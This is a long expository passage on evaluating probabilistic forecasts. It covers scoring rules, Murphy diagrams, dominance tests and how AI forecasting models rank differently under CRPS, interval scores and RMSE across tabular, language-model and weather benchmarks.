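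If the bookmaker set odds using model A from Roulston and Smith's example and the gambler bet using model B, her money would grow by about 12.5% per bet, although A has the better Brier score. The same interpretation applies to densities if they bet on narrow bins, because the ratio of their probabilities for a bin approaches the ratio of their densities as the bin narrows. In the failure-time example, Omar's log score was 0.429 better than Muli's, so if he bet against odds that Muli set, he would multiply his money by about 1.54 per product in the long run, although Muli has the better CRPS.

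In this game, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens loses everything and can never recover, so an infinite loss is the correct penalty. This is a reasonable model for an investor who reinvests everything or an insurer who prices many risks. It fits less well for a town with a floodgate, which cannot spread its wealth over river levels and usually survives a bad forecast. The model also has limits as a game between forecasters. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) notes that Kelly's original setting, a horse race, has separate outcomes rather than a continuous range, and gives the bettor and the bookmaker different roles.

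### Whose decisions count

No score is neutral about whose decisions count, so choosing a score means choosing how to weight them. For forecasts of a river's level, the CRPS gives a decision about a one-metre flood wall as much weight as one about a four-metre wall, even if no one has built anything at one metre. It also gives people who would pay 90% of the damage for protection as much weight as people who would pay 10%. Equal weighting of thresholds also depends on the scale, since equal weights per metre are not equal weights per percentage change.

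The weights should reflect the costs faced by the people who use the forecasts. Merkle and Steyvers point out that forecasters may see these costs differently, and the score they are shown can influence their view. A provider with many users may have to fall back on equal weights, and any evaluator who does so should check whether other plausible weights would change the ranking.

### Decisions that the representation leaves out

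The representation covers decisions that depend on whether a quantity passes a threshold, and sums of such decisions. A farmer whose spray works only between 10 and 20 °C needs the probability of that range, which is the difference between two values of the CDF. A decision with a single threshold needs only one value, so no weighting of thresholds and cost ratios reproduces the farmer's loss. The representation also doesn't cover decisions that depend on several quantities at once, such as whether two neighbouring hospitals will be full on the same day, because even perfect separate forecasts for the hospitals don't give the probability that both will be full.

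It also assumes that users take the forecast at face value. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) uses this term for users who apply the rule that would be right if the forecast were reliable. But a user who wants to act when the chance of a flood reaches 10%, and who has noticed that floods follow 5% forecasts about 10% of the time, can act when the forecast reaches 5%. A miscalibrated system may be more useful to her than its score suggests, if the miscalibration is stable enough to correct.

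Levinstein lists assumptions that the sum depends on, including that neither the user's action nor the forecast affects whether the event happens. This holds for closing a floodgate, which doesn't change the river upstream. But if a health agency forecasts a surge in admissions and people stay at home because of it, the surge may not come, and the agency would then get a worse score even though its warning worked.

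## Murphy diagrams: comparing forecasters across decisions

An evaluator who can't say which decisions matter most can compare the forecasters on all of them with a Murphy diagram, which plots each forecaster's average elementary score against the decision threshold. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster dominates the second. By the mixture theorem, the first then scores at least as well under every consistent scoring function. Ehm and colleagues named the diagram after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who drew similar plots for yes-or-no weather forecasts in 1977.

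### Drawing the diagram

Suppose that two systems, A and B, forecast the 0.9-quantile of a river's level. The evaluator then

1. collects both systems' forecasts and the outcome for the same set of days, reading off the 0.9-quantile if a system issues a full distribution;
2. makes a list of thresholds that contains every forecast and every outcome;
3. computes each system's elementary score for each day at each threshold, which is 0.9 for a miss, 0.1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise;
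4. averages the scores over the days, separately for each threshold;
5. plots the averages against the threshold, with one curve for each system; and
6. plots the difference between the two curves, with a confidence band around it.

Two days are enough to show the calculation. On the first day A forecasts 3.6 metres, B forecasts 4.0 and the river reaches 3.2. On the second day A forecasts 3.0 metres, B forecasts 3.4 and the river reaches 4.2. The average elementary scores are:

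| Threshold (m) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 3.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3.6 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4.2 | 0 | 0 |

B is better for barriers between 3.0 and 3.4 metres, because A missed the flood at those heights on the second day. A is better between 3.6 and 4.0 metres, because B raised a false alarm at those heights on the first day. The area under each curve is the system's average quantile score, 0.56 for A and 0.40 for B.

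The table needs no other thresholds because a day's elementary score changes only where the threshold passes a forecast or an outcome, so the curves are flat between neighbouring rows. With n days and two systems, there are at most 3n thresholds to check. If A's average score is no higher than B's at any of them, A dominates B on these data.

For forecasts of the mean, the curves slope instead of being flat. If the threshold θ lies between the two forecasts, the lower forecast's score minus the higher one's is y − θ, whether the outcome y is above or below θ. The difference is therefore a straight line between the two forecasts and zero outside them. The evaluator has to check the difference only at the forecasts and just below them, where it can jump.

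The evaluator computes the standard error of the average difference at each threshold, allowing for correlation between neighbouring days. The 95% confidence band extends about two standard errors to either side of the average difference.

### Four forecasters and a flood barrier

The four forecasters from the earlier comparison of bias and overconfidence show what the curves can look like. The outcome is tomorrow's river level in metres above its usual level, which follows a standard normal distribution. The 0.9-quantile is 1.28 metres for the correct forecaster, 2.56 for the vague one, 0.64 for the overconfident one and 1.78 for the shifted one.

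Each town on the river has a barrier with a gate and a cost ratio of 0.1, so it closes the gate if the forecast 0.9-quantile is above the barrier. With a one-metre barrier, a town that closes has a regret of 0.1 whenever the river stays below one metre, which has a probability of 0.841. Its expected regret is 0.084. A town that leaves the gate open has a regret of 0.9 with probability 0.159, so its expected regret is 0.143. The same calculation for other heights gives:

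| Barrier height (m above normal) | Expected regret, gate closed | Expected regret, gate open | Forecasters whose users close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.278 | All four |
| 1 | 0.084 | 0.143 | Correct, shifted, vague |
| 1.5 | 0.093 | 0.060 | Shifted, vague |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.020 | Vague |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.001 | None |

Each forecaster's Murphy curve follows the "closed" column up to her 0.9-quantile and the "open" column from there on. Closing the gate gives the lower score below 1.28 metres and leaving it open gives the lower score above that, so the correct forecaster has the lowest score at every height.

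The shifted forecaster dominates the vague one, meaning that no town on this river would do better with the vague forecaster, whatever the height of its barrier. Their users make the same decisions except at barriers between 1.78 and 2.56 metres, where the vague forecaster's users close the gate but should leave it open. At a two-metre barrier their loss is 0.098, compared with 0.020 for the shifted forecaster's users.

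The overconfident and vague forecasters' curves cross. Between 0.64 and 1.28 metres, the overconfident forecaster's users leave their gates open when they should close them. At one metre their regret is 0.143, against 0.084 for the vague forecaster's users. Between 1.28 and 2.56 metres, the vague forecaster's users choose wrongly. The overconfident forecaster has the better quantile score, 0.222 against 0.258, but a town with a one-metre barrier should still prefer the vague one.

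Ehm and colleagues prove a rule that explains both results. If two forecasts are on the same side of the true quantile, the closer one has an expected elementary score at least as good as the other's at every threshold. The shifted and vague forecasts are both too high, and the shifted one is closer. The overconfident forecast is too low and the vague one too high, so each is better for some barriers. The rule also holds for means. Suppose the true mean is μ and a forecaster gets the sign wrong, reporting −μ. Someone who always reports 0 dominates her, because 0 lies between −μ and μ.

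### Wind speeds, inflation and recessions

In one application, Ehm and colleagues compared two statistical methods that forecast the wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The more elaborate method, RST, uses a different equation for each wind regime and includes measurements from several places. The benchmark, AR, is a simple regression on past wind speeds. The comparison covered 5,136 hourly forecasts from May to November 2003.

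The 0.9-quantile forecasts of both methods were well calibrated, with 89.7% of outcomes below the RST forecast and 90.9% below the AR forecast. Wind speeds can't be negative, so these forecasts are also the upper ends of 90% intervals that start at zero. The RST intervals were shorter, averaging 9.2 metres per second against 9.7 for AR. RST also did better on the Murphy diagram.

The second application returned to the US inflation forecasts that Patton had studied, using 129 quarters from 1982 to 2014. The curves for the professional forecasters and the consumers cross, with the professionals doing better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones. This is possibly because the consumers' forecasts were more accurate during the years of high inflation up to 1992. But the wide confidence band for the difference includes zero at every threshold, so the crossing could be due to chance.

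The third concerned the probability of a recession in the current quarter, over 186 quarters from 1968 to 2014. At every cost ratio, the professional forecasters had a lower average elementary score than a statistical model based on interest rates, but the confidence band for the difference excluded zero only at low ratios. The comparison was somewhat unequal because the professionals had seen economic news from the current quarter and the model had not.

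*A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) uses Murphy diagrams to compare two machine-learning models that set premiums for motor insurance. The guide had already ranked the models by the Poisson deviance, a score for forecasts of the mean that gives each threshold θ the weight 2/θ and so counts errors about cheap policies most. One of the models, LightGBM, scored better at thresholds across almost the whole range of premiums, so its lead hardly depends on that choice of weights.

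*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares statistical models that use the time a human needs for a task to predict whether an AI system will complete it. The data come from METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a software task can be before an AI system fails at it half the time. Nguyen and Fithian drew Murphy diagrams and computed several proper scores on data left out of the fitting, and their new models scored better overall than one from earlier METR work.

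Tammet and colleagues drew diagrams for deciding whether a person should check an AI system's answer before releasing it. The threshold is the cost of the check divided by the loss from releasing a faulty answer. The curves for four of their formulas for combining two fault probabilities meet at a threshold of 0.5, where all four formulas lead to the same decision.

### Diagrams for expected shortfall

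An evaluator can score expected shortfall only together with a quantile, so it needs its own elementary score. Ziegel and colleagues derived one and showed that it corresponds to the decision to sell a put option, a contract that compensates its buyer for losses beyond an agreed level.

Let p be the probability of the tail, q the forecast of the quantile and s the forecast of the expected shortfall, with larger values meaning larger losses. The seller pays the buyer any loss beyond q and receives a premium of p(θ − q), where θ is the threshold. Her expected profit is p(θ − m(q)), where m(q) is the function from earlier. That function is lowest at the true quantile, where it equals the true expected shortfall. She should therefore set q at the true quantile, and sell only if the expected shortfall is at or below θ.

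For an outcome y, the elementary score is her regret divided by p:

- max(θ − y, 0) if s is above θ, so that she doesn't sell, and
- q + max(y − q, 0)/p − θ + max(θ − y, 0) if s is at or below θ, so that she does.

Suppose the tail is the worst 10%, θ is 12, and she forecasts a quantile of 8 and an expected shortfall of 11. She sells the option for 0.1 × (12 − 8) = 0.4. If the loss is 7, she keeps the 0.4. With perfect foresight she would have set q at 7 and earned 0.5, so her regret is 0.1 and her score is 1. If the loss is 15, she pays out 7 and is 6.6 worse off than if she hadn't sold, so her score is 66.

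The full family of scoring functions for the quantile and expected shortfall together also includes the ordinary elementary scores for the quantile. Ziegel and colleagues leave these out, which gives the expected shortfall as much influence as possible and reduces the comparison to one curve per forecaster.

They compared three models' forecasts of the 2.5% quantile and expected shortfall of daily returns on the American S&P 500 and German DAX stock indices from 2006 to 2016. The HEAVY model uses price movements within each day, while the GARCH model uses only daily returns. Historical simulation uses the quantile and expected shortfall of the previous 1,500 days' returns as its forecast. HEAVY had the lowest curve at the vast majority of thresholds for both indices, and historical simulation did much worse than the other two.

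For the S&P 500, historical simulation did worst on the diagram, yet the share of days on which losses passed its forecast quantile was the most accurate. That share should be 2.5%, and it was 2.9% with historical simulation, 4.0% with GARCH and 4.2% with HEAVY. Historical simulation barely reacts when markets become turbulent, and its average forecast was far more pessimistic than those of the other two methods.

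Researchers have drawn similar diagrams for other measures of financial risk. *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2020) covers the average of the quantiles between two levels. *Forecasting and Backtesting Gradient Allocations of Expected Shortfall* (Koike, Chen and Lin, 2024) covers the amount each part of a portfolio contributes to its total expected shortfall.

### Testing a whole curve

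A confidence band for the difference covers the true value 95% of the time at each threshold. If an evaluator scans the whole curve for a place where the band excludes zero, the chance of finding one is more than 5%, even if the two systems are equally good. With 50 independent thresholds, the chance would be 92%. The actual chance is lower because neighbouring thresholds depend on many of the same cases.

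Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, propose a test of the hypothesis that system A dominates system B, using the whole curve. If A dominates, its curve should not be far above B's anywhere, so the test measures the total area where A's curve is above B's. To see how large this area could be by chance, the evaluator randomly swaps the two systems' scores in each case with probability one half, recomputes the area, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the observed area is larger than almost all the random ones, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis. Each swap applies to a case's scores at every threshold, so the random curves keep the dependence between neighbouring thresholds.

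In simulations with 200 cases and two equally good forecasters, the test rejected the hypothesis about 5% of the time, as intended. In the recession data, it rejected the hypothesis that the statistical model dominates the professionals (p = 0.01) and gave no evidence against the hypothesis that the professionals dominate the model (p = 0.99).

Ziegel and colleagues use a similar test for expected shortfall. They test A against B separately at each point on a grid of thresholds, then correct the p-values for the number of tests by swapping the two models' labels at random, day by day. They reject the hypothesis that A dominates B if the smallest corrected p-value is below the chosen level. Their results were:

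| Hypothesis | p-value, S&P 500 | p-value, DAX |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation dominates HEAVY | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HEAVY dominates historical simulation | 0.772 | 0.876 |
| GARCH dominates HEAVY | 0.000 | 0.174 |
| HEAVY dominates GARCH | 0.998 | 0.924 |

One sentence in the paper says that the S&P 500 data contradict HEAVY's dominance over GARCH, but the p-values and the diagram show the opposite.

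An evaluator needs to run such a test in both directions. If she rejects A's dominance but not B's, as in the S&P 500 comparisons, B is better for at least some decisions and may be for all of them. If she rejects both, each system is better for some decisions and the curves really cross. If she rejects neither, as with HEAVY and GARCH on the DAX, the data are too weak to tell the systems apart. A high p-value never proves dominance, because the test can miss a small disadvantage at a few thresholds.

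The theory behind both tests is incomplete. Ehm and Krüger's guarantee against false rejections depends on an inequality that they conjecture. Ziegel and colleagues leave open whether swapping labels gives the right p-values in general, since it assumes that the two models' scores are interchangeable, a stronger condition than equal averages. Their test worked well in simulations, but when they added the quantile's elementary scores and ignored correlation over time, the p-values tended to be small for every hypothesis, including opposite ones. They suspect that the quantile scores depend on one another over time in an unusual way. After they allowed for the correlation, the results were again similar to those in the table.

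### One diagram, one feature

Each Murphy diagram covers a single quantile level, the mean or a single yes-or-no event, and dominance in one diagram implies little about the rest of the distribution. The shifted forecaster dominates the vague one at the 0.9 level, but the vague forecaster dominates at the median, because her median is exactly right and the shifted forecaster's is half a metre too high. Their curves cross at the 0.1 level, because the shifted forecast is too high there and the vague one too low.

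An evaluator who needs to compare whole distributions can draw a Murphy diagram for each of several quantile levels. She can also plot the average Brier score at each threshold, as Taggart and colleagues do for their five forecasters. Each point on the Brier score curve averages over all cost ratios, so the curve can hide cases where users with the same threshold but different costs would prefer different forecasters.

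### When the curves cross

The most common complaint about Murphy diagrams is that they often don't show which forecaster is better overall. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) describes dominance as a "rare situation", and Ziegel and colleagues concede that an inconclusive diagram may be undesirable for someone who has to make a decision. For example, a bank that needs a single risk model still has to choose between two models when their curves cross.

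However, when the best forecaster depends on the decision, a single score picks one using weights that the evaluator may never have looked at. The diagram shows which users would do better with a different forecaster. In the data on forecasts of world events described earlier, forecaster 3 had the lowest score over a wide range of cost ratios, but forecaster 9 was best for ratios between 0.02 and 0.04. Someone who needs to act on a 3% chance would have done better with forecaster 9, though 21 events are too few to be confident about this.

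A provider with many users can pass this information on and let them choose. If it has to pick one system, it can choose weights for the thresholds and compare the weighted areas under the curves. Taggart and colleagues do this with 0.9-quantile forecasts of when a product will fail. Omar, who expects products to last too long, does better at decision thresholds up to about six months, and Penny, who expects them to fail too soon, does better beyond seven months. With equal weight on every threshold up to six months, Omar wins by 0.096 to 0.126. With equal weight up to 12 months, Penny wins by 0.311 to 0.509. A company with a six-month warranty could therefore defend choosing Omar, and one with a 12-month warranty could defend choosing Penny.

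Once the barrier heights are known, the same method shows whether the overconfident or the vague flood forecaster is the better choice. If the heights are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 metres above the normal level, the overconfident forecaster's total regret is 0.046 higher than the correct forecaster's, and the vague forecaster's is only 0.004 higher. If they are between one and three metres, the figures are 0.008 and 0.082, and the overconfident forecaster is better.

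An evaluator who sees the curves first can pick weights that make her favourite win. She should fix the weights before she compares the systems, and base them on facts such as the heights of barriers and the costs of closing them. Crossings outside the range of existing barrier heights then don't matter. Ehm and colleagues recommend the diagrams mainly when no single scoring function is available, either because a forecast has many users or because their costs are unknown or confidential.

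## How AI forecasters rank under different scores

When Murphy curves cross, the best forecaster depends on the decision the forecasts inform. Several benchmarks of AI systems now report more than one score, so an evaluator can see how often and how much the choice of score changes a ranking.

### Models that fill in a column of a table

In ScoringBench, Landsgesell and colleagues compared 51 models on 101 datasets, including house prices, wine ratings and bike rentals, with results dated 8 September 2026. They split up to 3,000 rows of each dataset into five parts and had each model predict each part after seeing the other four. They then ranked the models on each dataset and averaged each model's ranks across the datasets.

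The strongest entrants are tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICLv2. Developers train these models in advance, and they can then make predictions for a new table from its example rows without further training. Most other entrants learn each dataset from scratch, including XGBoost and CatBoost, which combine many small decision trees. The table shows where some models rank on three leaderboards. RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared error.

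| Model | CRPS | 90% interval score | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular (foundation model) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TabPFN v3 (foundation model) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| TabPFN v2.6 (foundation model) | 28 | 28 | 22 |
| TabICLv2 with a conformal wrapper | 31 | 32 | 30 |
| CatBoost, predicting quantiles | 35 | 40 | 33 |
| NGBoost (decision trees that predict a normal distribution) | 38 | 35 | 37 |
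| Forest diffusion flow (decision trees that generate samples) | 41 | 50 | 34 |

The first four places are the same on all three leaderboards, and the same 28 models fill the first 28 places. All 28 are foundation models or versions of them fine-tuned (trained further) for this kind of task. So a user would have no reason to prefer decision trees to the leading foundation models under any of these three scores. Landsgesell and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of 3,000 rows may have helped the foundation models a little, because the other methods gain more from large tables.

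Some of the 28 models change rank a lot between scores, but these changes look larger than they are because 20 of the 28 are versions of a single model, TabPFN v2.5, that the researchers fine-tuned with different losses. These versions score almost alike, so a small change in another model's score can move it past a whole group of them. TabICLv2 ranks seven places higher on the interval score than on the CRPS, and all seven models it overtakes are fine-tuned versions of TabPFN v2.5. Without the TabPFN v2.5 family, TabICLv2 would be fourth, fourth and fifth on the three leaderboards, and TabPFN v2.6 would be seventh, seventh and sixth.

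The changes lower in the ranking are more informative. Forest diffusion flow ranks 34th on RMSE but second to last on the interval score, so its average predictions are much better than its intervals. Someone who looked only at RMSE would choose it over NGBoost.

The conformal wrapper builds a predictive distribution from a model's predictions and its errors on held-out rows, to make intervals contain the outcome as often as they should, on average over all rows. Wrapping TabICLv2 made its mean rank worse on all three leaderboards, from 14.1 to 32.0 on the CRPS, from 12.6 to 33.7 on the interval score and from 15.9 to 23.2 on RMSE. TabICLv2 already issues a distribution that changes shape from row to row, and the wrapper probably loses some of that detail. A user who needs guaranteed average coverage may still accept the worse ranks, including the one on the interval score.

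### Training on one score and ranking on another

One might expect a model to do best on the score that its developers used for training. Landsgesell and colleagues tested this in their study of fine-tuning, in which they trained copies of TabPFN v2.5 with different losses and scored each copy on all of them. Many of the losses belong to the energy score family,

ES(F, y) = E|X − y|^β − ½ E|X − X′|^β,

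where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and β lies between 0 and 2. With β = 1 this is the CRPS. Smaller values of β reduce the influence of large errors, and at β = 2 the score becomes the squared error of the forecast's mean.

The ScoringBench leaderboards include these copies. Their places among the 51 models are:

| Loss used for fine-tuning | CRPS | 90% interval score | RMSE |
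|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| CRPS | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| 90% interval score | 26 | 17 | 28 |
| Squared error | 14 | 18 | 5 |
| Energy score, β = 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Continuous ranked log score (CRLS) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Training a copy on the interval score or squared error improves its rank on that score, but the copy trained on the CRLS beats each specialist on the score that specialist was trained on. The copy trained with β = 0.5 was among the best at every value of β the researchers used for evaluation. The gains are small in absolute terms, and training on squared error lowered RMSE by only about 1% on average.

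Landsgesell and colleagues suggest that the loss interacts with the length of training and the size of the model, but their experiments do not separate these causes. Another possible explanation is statistical. Suppose that outcomes follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and fairly heavy tails. Minimizing squared error on a sample of these outcomes gives their mean, and minimizing absolute error gives their median. In large samples, the median has only half the mean's variance around the true centre, because extreme outcomes affect it less. A model trained on absolute error would therefore make better forecasts in this case, even when scored by squared error. When data is limited, developers can try several training losses and choose among the resulting models using the score that represents the users' decisions.

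A low training loss can also hide a problem with the spread. Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, compared two kinds of emulator, a fast AI substitute for a physical simulation. One was an ensemble model trained on a version of the CRPS. The other was a generative model that turns random noise into a forecast, working on compressed data. Both had about 80 million parameters and the same computing budget. The coverage error in the table is the average gap between stated and actual coverage, for intervals from 5% to 95%:

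| Simulated system | Generative model's CRPS compared with the ensemble's | Ensemble's coverage error | Generative model's coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advection and diffusion | 48% higher | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Turbulent fluid | 44% higher | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Chemical reaction | 2% lower | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Quantum fluid | 13% higher | 0.04 | 0.24 |

On the first system, the CRPS and the coverage error favour different models. On the quantum fluid they favour the same model, but the models differ by 13% in CRPS and by a factor of six in coverage error. This is probably because the CRPS penalises overconfidence only mildly.

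The researchers noticed that in some training runs, an ensemble's coverage got worse while its CRPS-based loss on held-out data kept improving. They therefore chose which version of each ensemble to keep by its interval score, averaged over several levels. This gave coverage comparable to or better than that from choosing by the training loss.

### Language models and 90% intervals

Most tests of forecasting by language models use questions about whether an event will happen. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for numbers instead. An automated process wrote 1,000 questions from news articles, and the answers appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. One question was how large the world's silver shortfall would be in 2025, and the answer was 117.6 million ounces. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles from earlier in 2025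 before giving a 90% interval.

The study reports coverage and an interval score computed on logarithms, so that being wrong by a factor of two costs the same for hundreds as for millions. For the silver question, four possible answers would score as follows:

| Interval (million ounces) | Contains the answer? | Log interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 150 | Yes | 0.41 |
| 10 to 1,000 | Yes | 4.61 |
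| 50 to 110 | No | 2.12 |
| 20 to 40 | No | 22.26 |

The first two answers get the same score on coverage, as do the last two. The near miss in the third row gets a better interval score than the useless interval in the second.

No model reached 90% coverage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by xAI's Grok 4 with 76.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, 61.5%. All the models were overconfident, especially for large numbers. Most covered over 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000.

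Some models ranked differently on the log interval score than on coverage. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than its successor GPT-5.4 (74.6% against 75.3%) but a clearly better interval score. Claude Opus 4.6 also had lower coverage (73.6%) than GPT-5.4 but a better interval score (7.00 against 7.32).

The disagreement is wider in another part of the study, where the models received some background on each question but could not search. The researchers also varied how much reasoning the models did before answering:

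| Model | Reasoning effort | Coverage | Log interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Low | 77.1% | 7.43 |
| GPT-5.1 | High | 76.0% | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 65.4% | 7.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 72.6% | 6.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Low | 69.9% | 8.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | High | 72.7% | 7.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Low | 63.1% | 8.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | High | 65.0% | 8.29 |

With low effort, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 have almost the same interval score, although Opus 4.5's coverage is 12 percentage points lower. Its intervals must therefore have been narrower or its misses smaller. With high effort, Opus 4.5 has the best interval score in the table, ahead of GPT-5.1, which covers more answers. Sonnet 4.5 has about the same coverage as Opus 4.5 at that setting but a much worse score.

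If a user acts on the ends of the interval, the interval score is a better guide than coverage for choosing a model. Coverage shows whether she can take the stated 90% literally, and she can't for any of these models.

The wording of the request affected scores more than the choice between the two leading companies' models. When the researchers asked for an interval without specifying a 90% probability, GPT-5.4's score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44 and Opus 4.6's from 7.00 to 10.71. A forecaster can't optimize a score for a feature that nobody has specified, which is a version of Gneiting's argument about "best forecasts".

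Some of the questions may test only recall. The researchers tried to filter these out, but one of their three published examples asks how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide by 2035. Governments had settled on 300 billion dollars a year in November 2024. Such questions would raise every model's coverage, so coverage of unknown quantities may be even lower. The leading companies have since replaced the models in the study, so its ranking is out of date, but the difference between the two measures does not depend on the particular models.

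### Language models against five data points

A score is easier to interpret next to that of a simple competitor. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked language models to estimate 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The researchers computed the true values from three large datasets on jobs (Glassdoor), company finance (PitchBook) and health (the US survey NHANES). They chose the conditions defining each group at random, so that the models would have read few of the answers. Each model stated its belief as a normal, lognormal or beta distribution.

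The competitor was a simple statistical estimate from five randomly chosen rows of the data. This is a weak opponent. If adults' weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of five of them is typically off by about 9 kg. The table shows each model's CRPS divided by that of the five-row estimate, so a value above 1 means that the model did worse:

| Model | Company finance | Health | Jobs |
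|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |

Only o3-mini on company finance beat the five-row estimate, and by just 1%. But the comparison looks different under a simpler measure, which is how often the mean of a model's distribution was closer to the truth than the five-row estimate. On the health statistics, o4-mini's mean was closer 74% of the time, even though its CRPS was 17% worse.

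Both results can be true, because a count of wins doesn't reflect how large the errors are. The model can be slightly closer on most statistics and far off on a few. The CRPS also depends on the forecast's spread, and the models tended to be overconfident about health. A user who will act on many such estimates and loses more from larger errors should use the CRPS.

All five models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. The models' forecasts were more useful than the table suggests. Combining o4-mini's distribution with the five rows of data gave a result closer to the truth than the five rows alone in about 70% of cases in each domain. Someone with a little data should therefore score the combination, since that is what they would use.

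### Weather models and smooth forecasts

Comparisons of weather models have long relied on RMSE, which favours smooth forecasts. Suppose a storm will lower the air pressure by 20 hectopascals in one of two towns, with equal probability. One model simulates a single realistic storm in one of the towns. Half the time it is exactly right, and half the time it is off by 20 in both towns, so its average squared error is 200. The other model forecasts a drop of 10 in both towns. It is always off by 10, so its average squared error is 100, although the weather it forecasts can't happen. Under absolute error, the two models tie at 10.

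As in the comparison on weather records, AI models trained on squared error forecast like the second model, and ECMWF's HRES more like the first. Nobody can retrain HRES to suit a benchmark. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, therefore proposed a comparison that does not depend on which single number a model reports. (AIWP stands for AI-based weather prediction and NWP for numerical, or physics-based, weather prediction.)

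The method uses the outcomes to turn single-number forecasts into predictive distributions, as in the study of weather records by Biegert and colleagues. It chooses the distributions that minimize the average CRPS, subject to the rule that a higher forecast must never get a distribution with lower quantiles. The researchers call the resulting average the potential CRPS.

Suppose that on three days a model forecasts 10, 12 and 15 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 11, 9 and 16 °C. The higher of the first two forecasts had the lower outcome, so the method pools those days and gives each a 50% chance of 9 °C and a 50% chance of 11 °C. It gives the third day a 100% chance of 16 °C. The CRPS is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the potential CRPS is their average, 0.33. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so adding five degrees to every forecast would not change the result. Three days are far too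 few for real use; the researchers had about 730 forecasts for each place.

A simulation shows what the method removes. Four forecasters have the same information about 10,000 outcomes, but each reports a different number:

| What the forecaster reports | RMSE | Absolute error | Quantile score, 0.9-quantile | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weather signal itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
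| The mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| The median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| The 0.9-quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

The mean, the median and the 0.9-quantile each rank first under the score that is consistent for them. The potential CRPS is the same for all four forecasters because they have the same information.

Gneiting and colleagues then applied the method to 2020 forecasts of air pressure, temperature and wind near the surface, comparing HRES with two AI models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, up to ten days ahead. When all three started from the same ECMWF estimate of the current weather, GraphCast had the best potential CRPS for every variable and lead time. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind but did worse on temperature. GraphCast's lead is therefore not just due to squared error. In an older benchmark, using forecasts from 2017 and 2018, physics-based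 models clearly beat the AI models of that time on the same measure.

The temperature ranking changed when the AI models started from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The better model then depended on whether the researchers scored the forecasts against ERA5 or ECMWF's operational estimate. ERA5 also uses observations made some hours after the forecast starts, which no forecaster has in real time.

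A single simulation can still be at a disadvantage under the potential CRPS. Suppose that on half of all days a town has a 90% chance of a storm that lowers the pressure by 20 hectopascals, and on the other half a 10% chance. A model that forecasts the average predicts a drop of 18 or 2, so the chance of a storm can be worked out exactly from its forecast. Its expected potential CRPS is 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8. A model that simulates one possible outcome predicts a drop of 20 or 0, and a storm occurs on only 82% of the days when it predicts one. Its expected potential CRPS is 20 × 0.82 × 0.18 = 2.95, even though it simulates storms with the right probabilities. Running the simulation many times would recover the true chance.

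The results for HRES fit this pattern. Its potential CRPS was close to the CRPS of ECMWF's full ensemble overall, but worse at seven and ten days, when the weather is harder to predict and a single simulation is less informative. Potential CRPS is useful for models that issue a single number. If both systems issue ensembles, comparing their CRPS directly is fairer, as in the earlier comparison of ensembles on heat.

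### Which changes of rank exceed the noise

ScoringBench treats two models as different only if their mean ranks are more than about 8.4 apart. On the CRPS, the first 22 models are within that distance of the leader. TabICLv2 ranked 12th, 5th and 13th on the three leaderboards but was within that distance of the leader on all of them, so its changes in rank could be due to chance. The threshold is strict because it allows for comparisons among all 1,275 pairs of models. A test of one pair chosen in advance could detect smaller differences.

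No model is significantly better than another on one of the three leaderboards and significantly worse than it on a different one. The clearest changes are between models that differ significantly on one score but not on another. The conformal wrapper made TabICLv2 worse by 18 mean ranks on the CRPS and 21 on the interval score, both well above the significance threshold, but by only 7 on RMSE. Forest diffusion flow is significantly worse than NGBoost on the interval score and slightly, but not significantly, better on RMSE. In both cases, a user who checked only RMSE would miss a defect in the predictive distributions.

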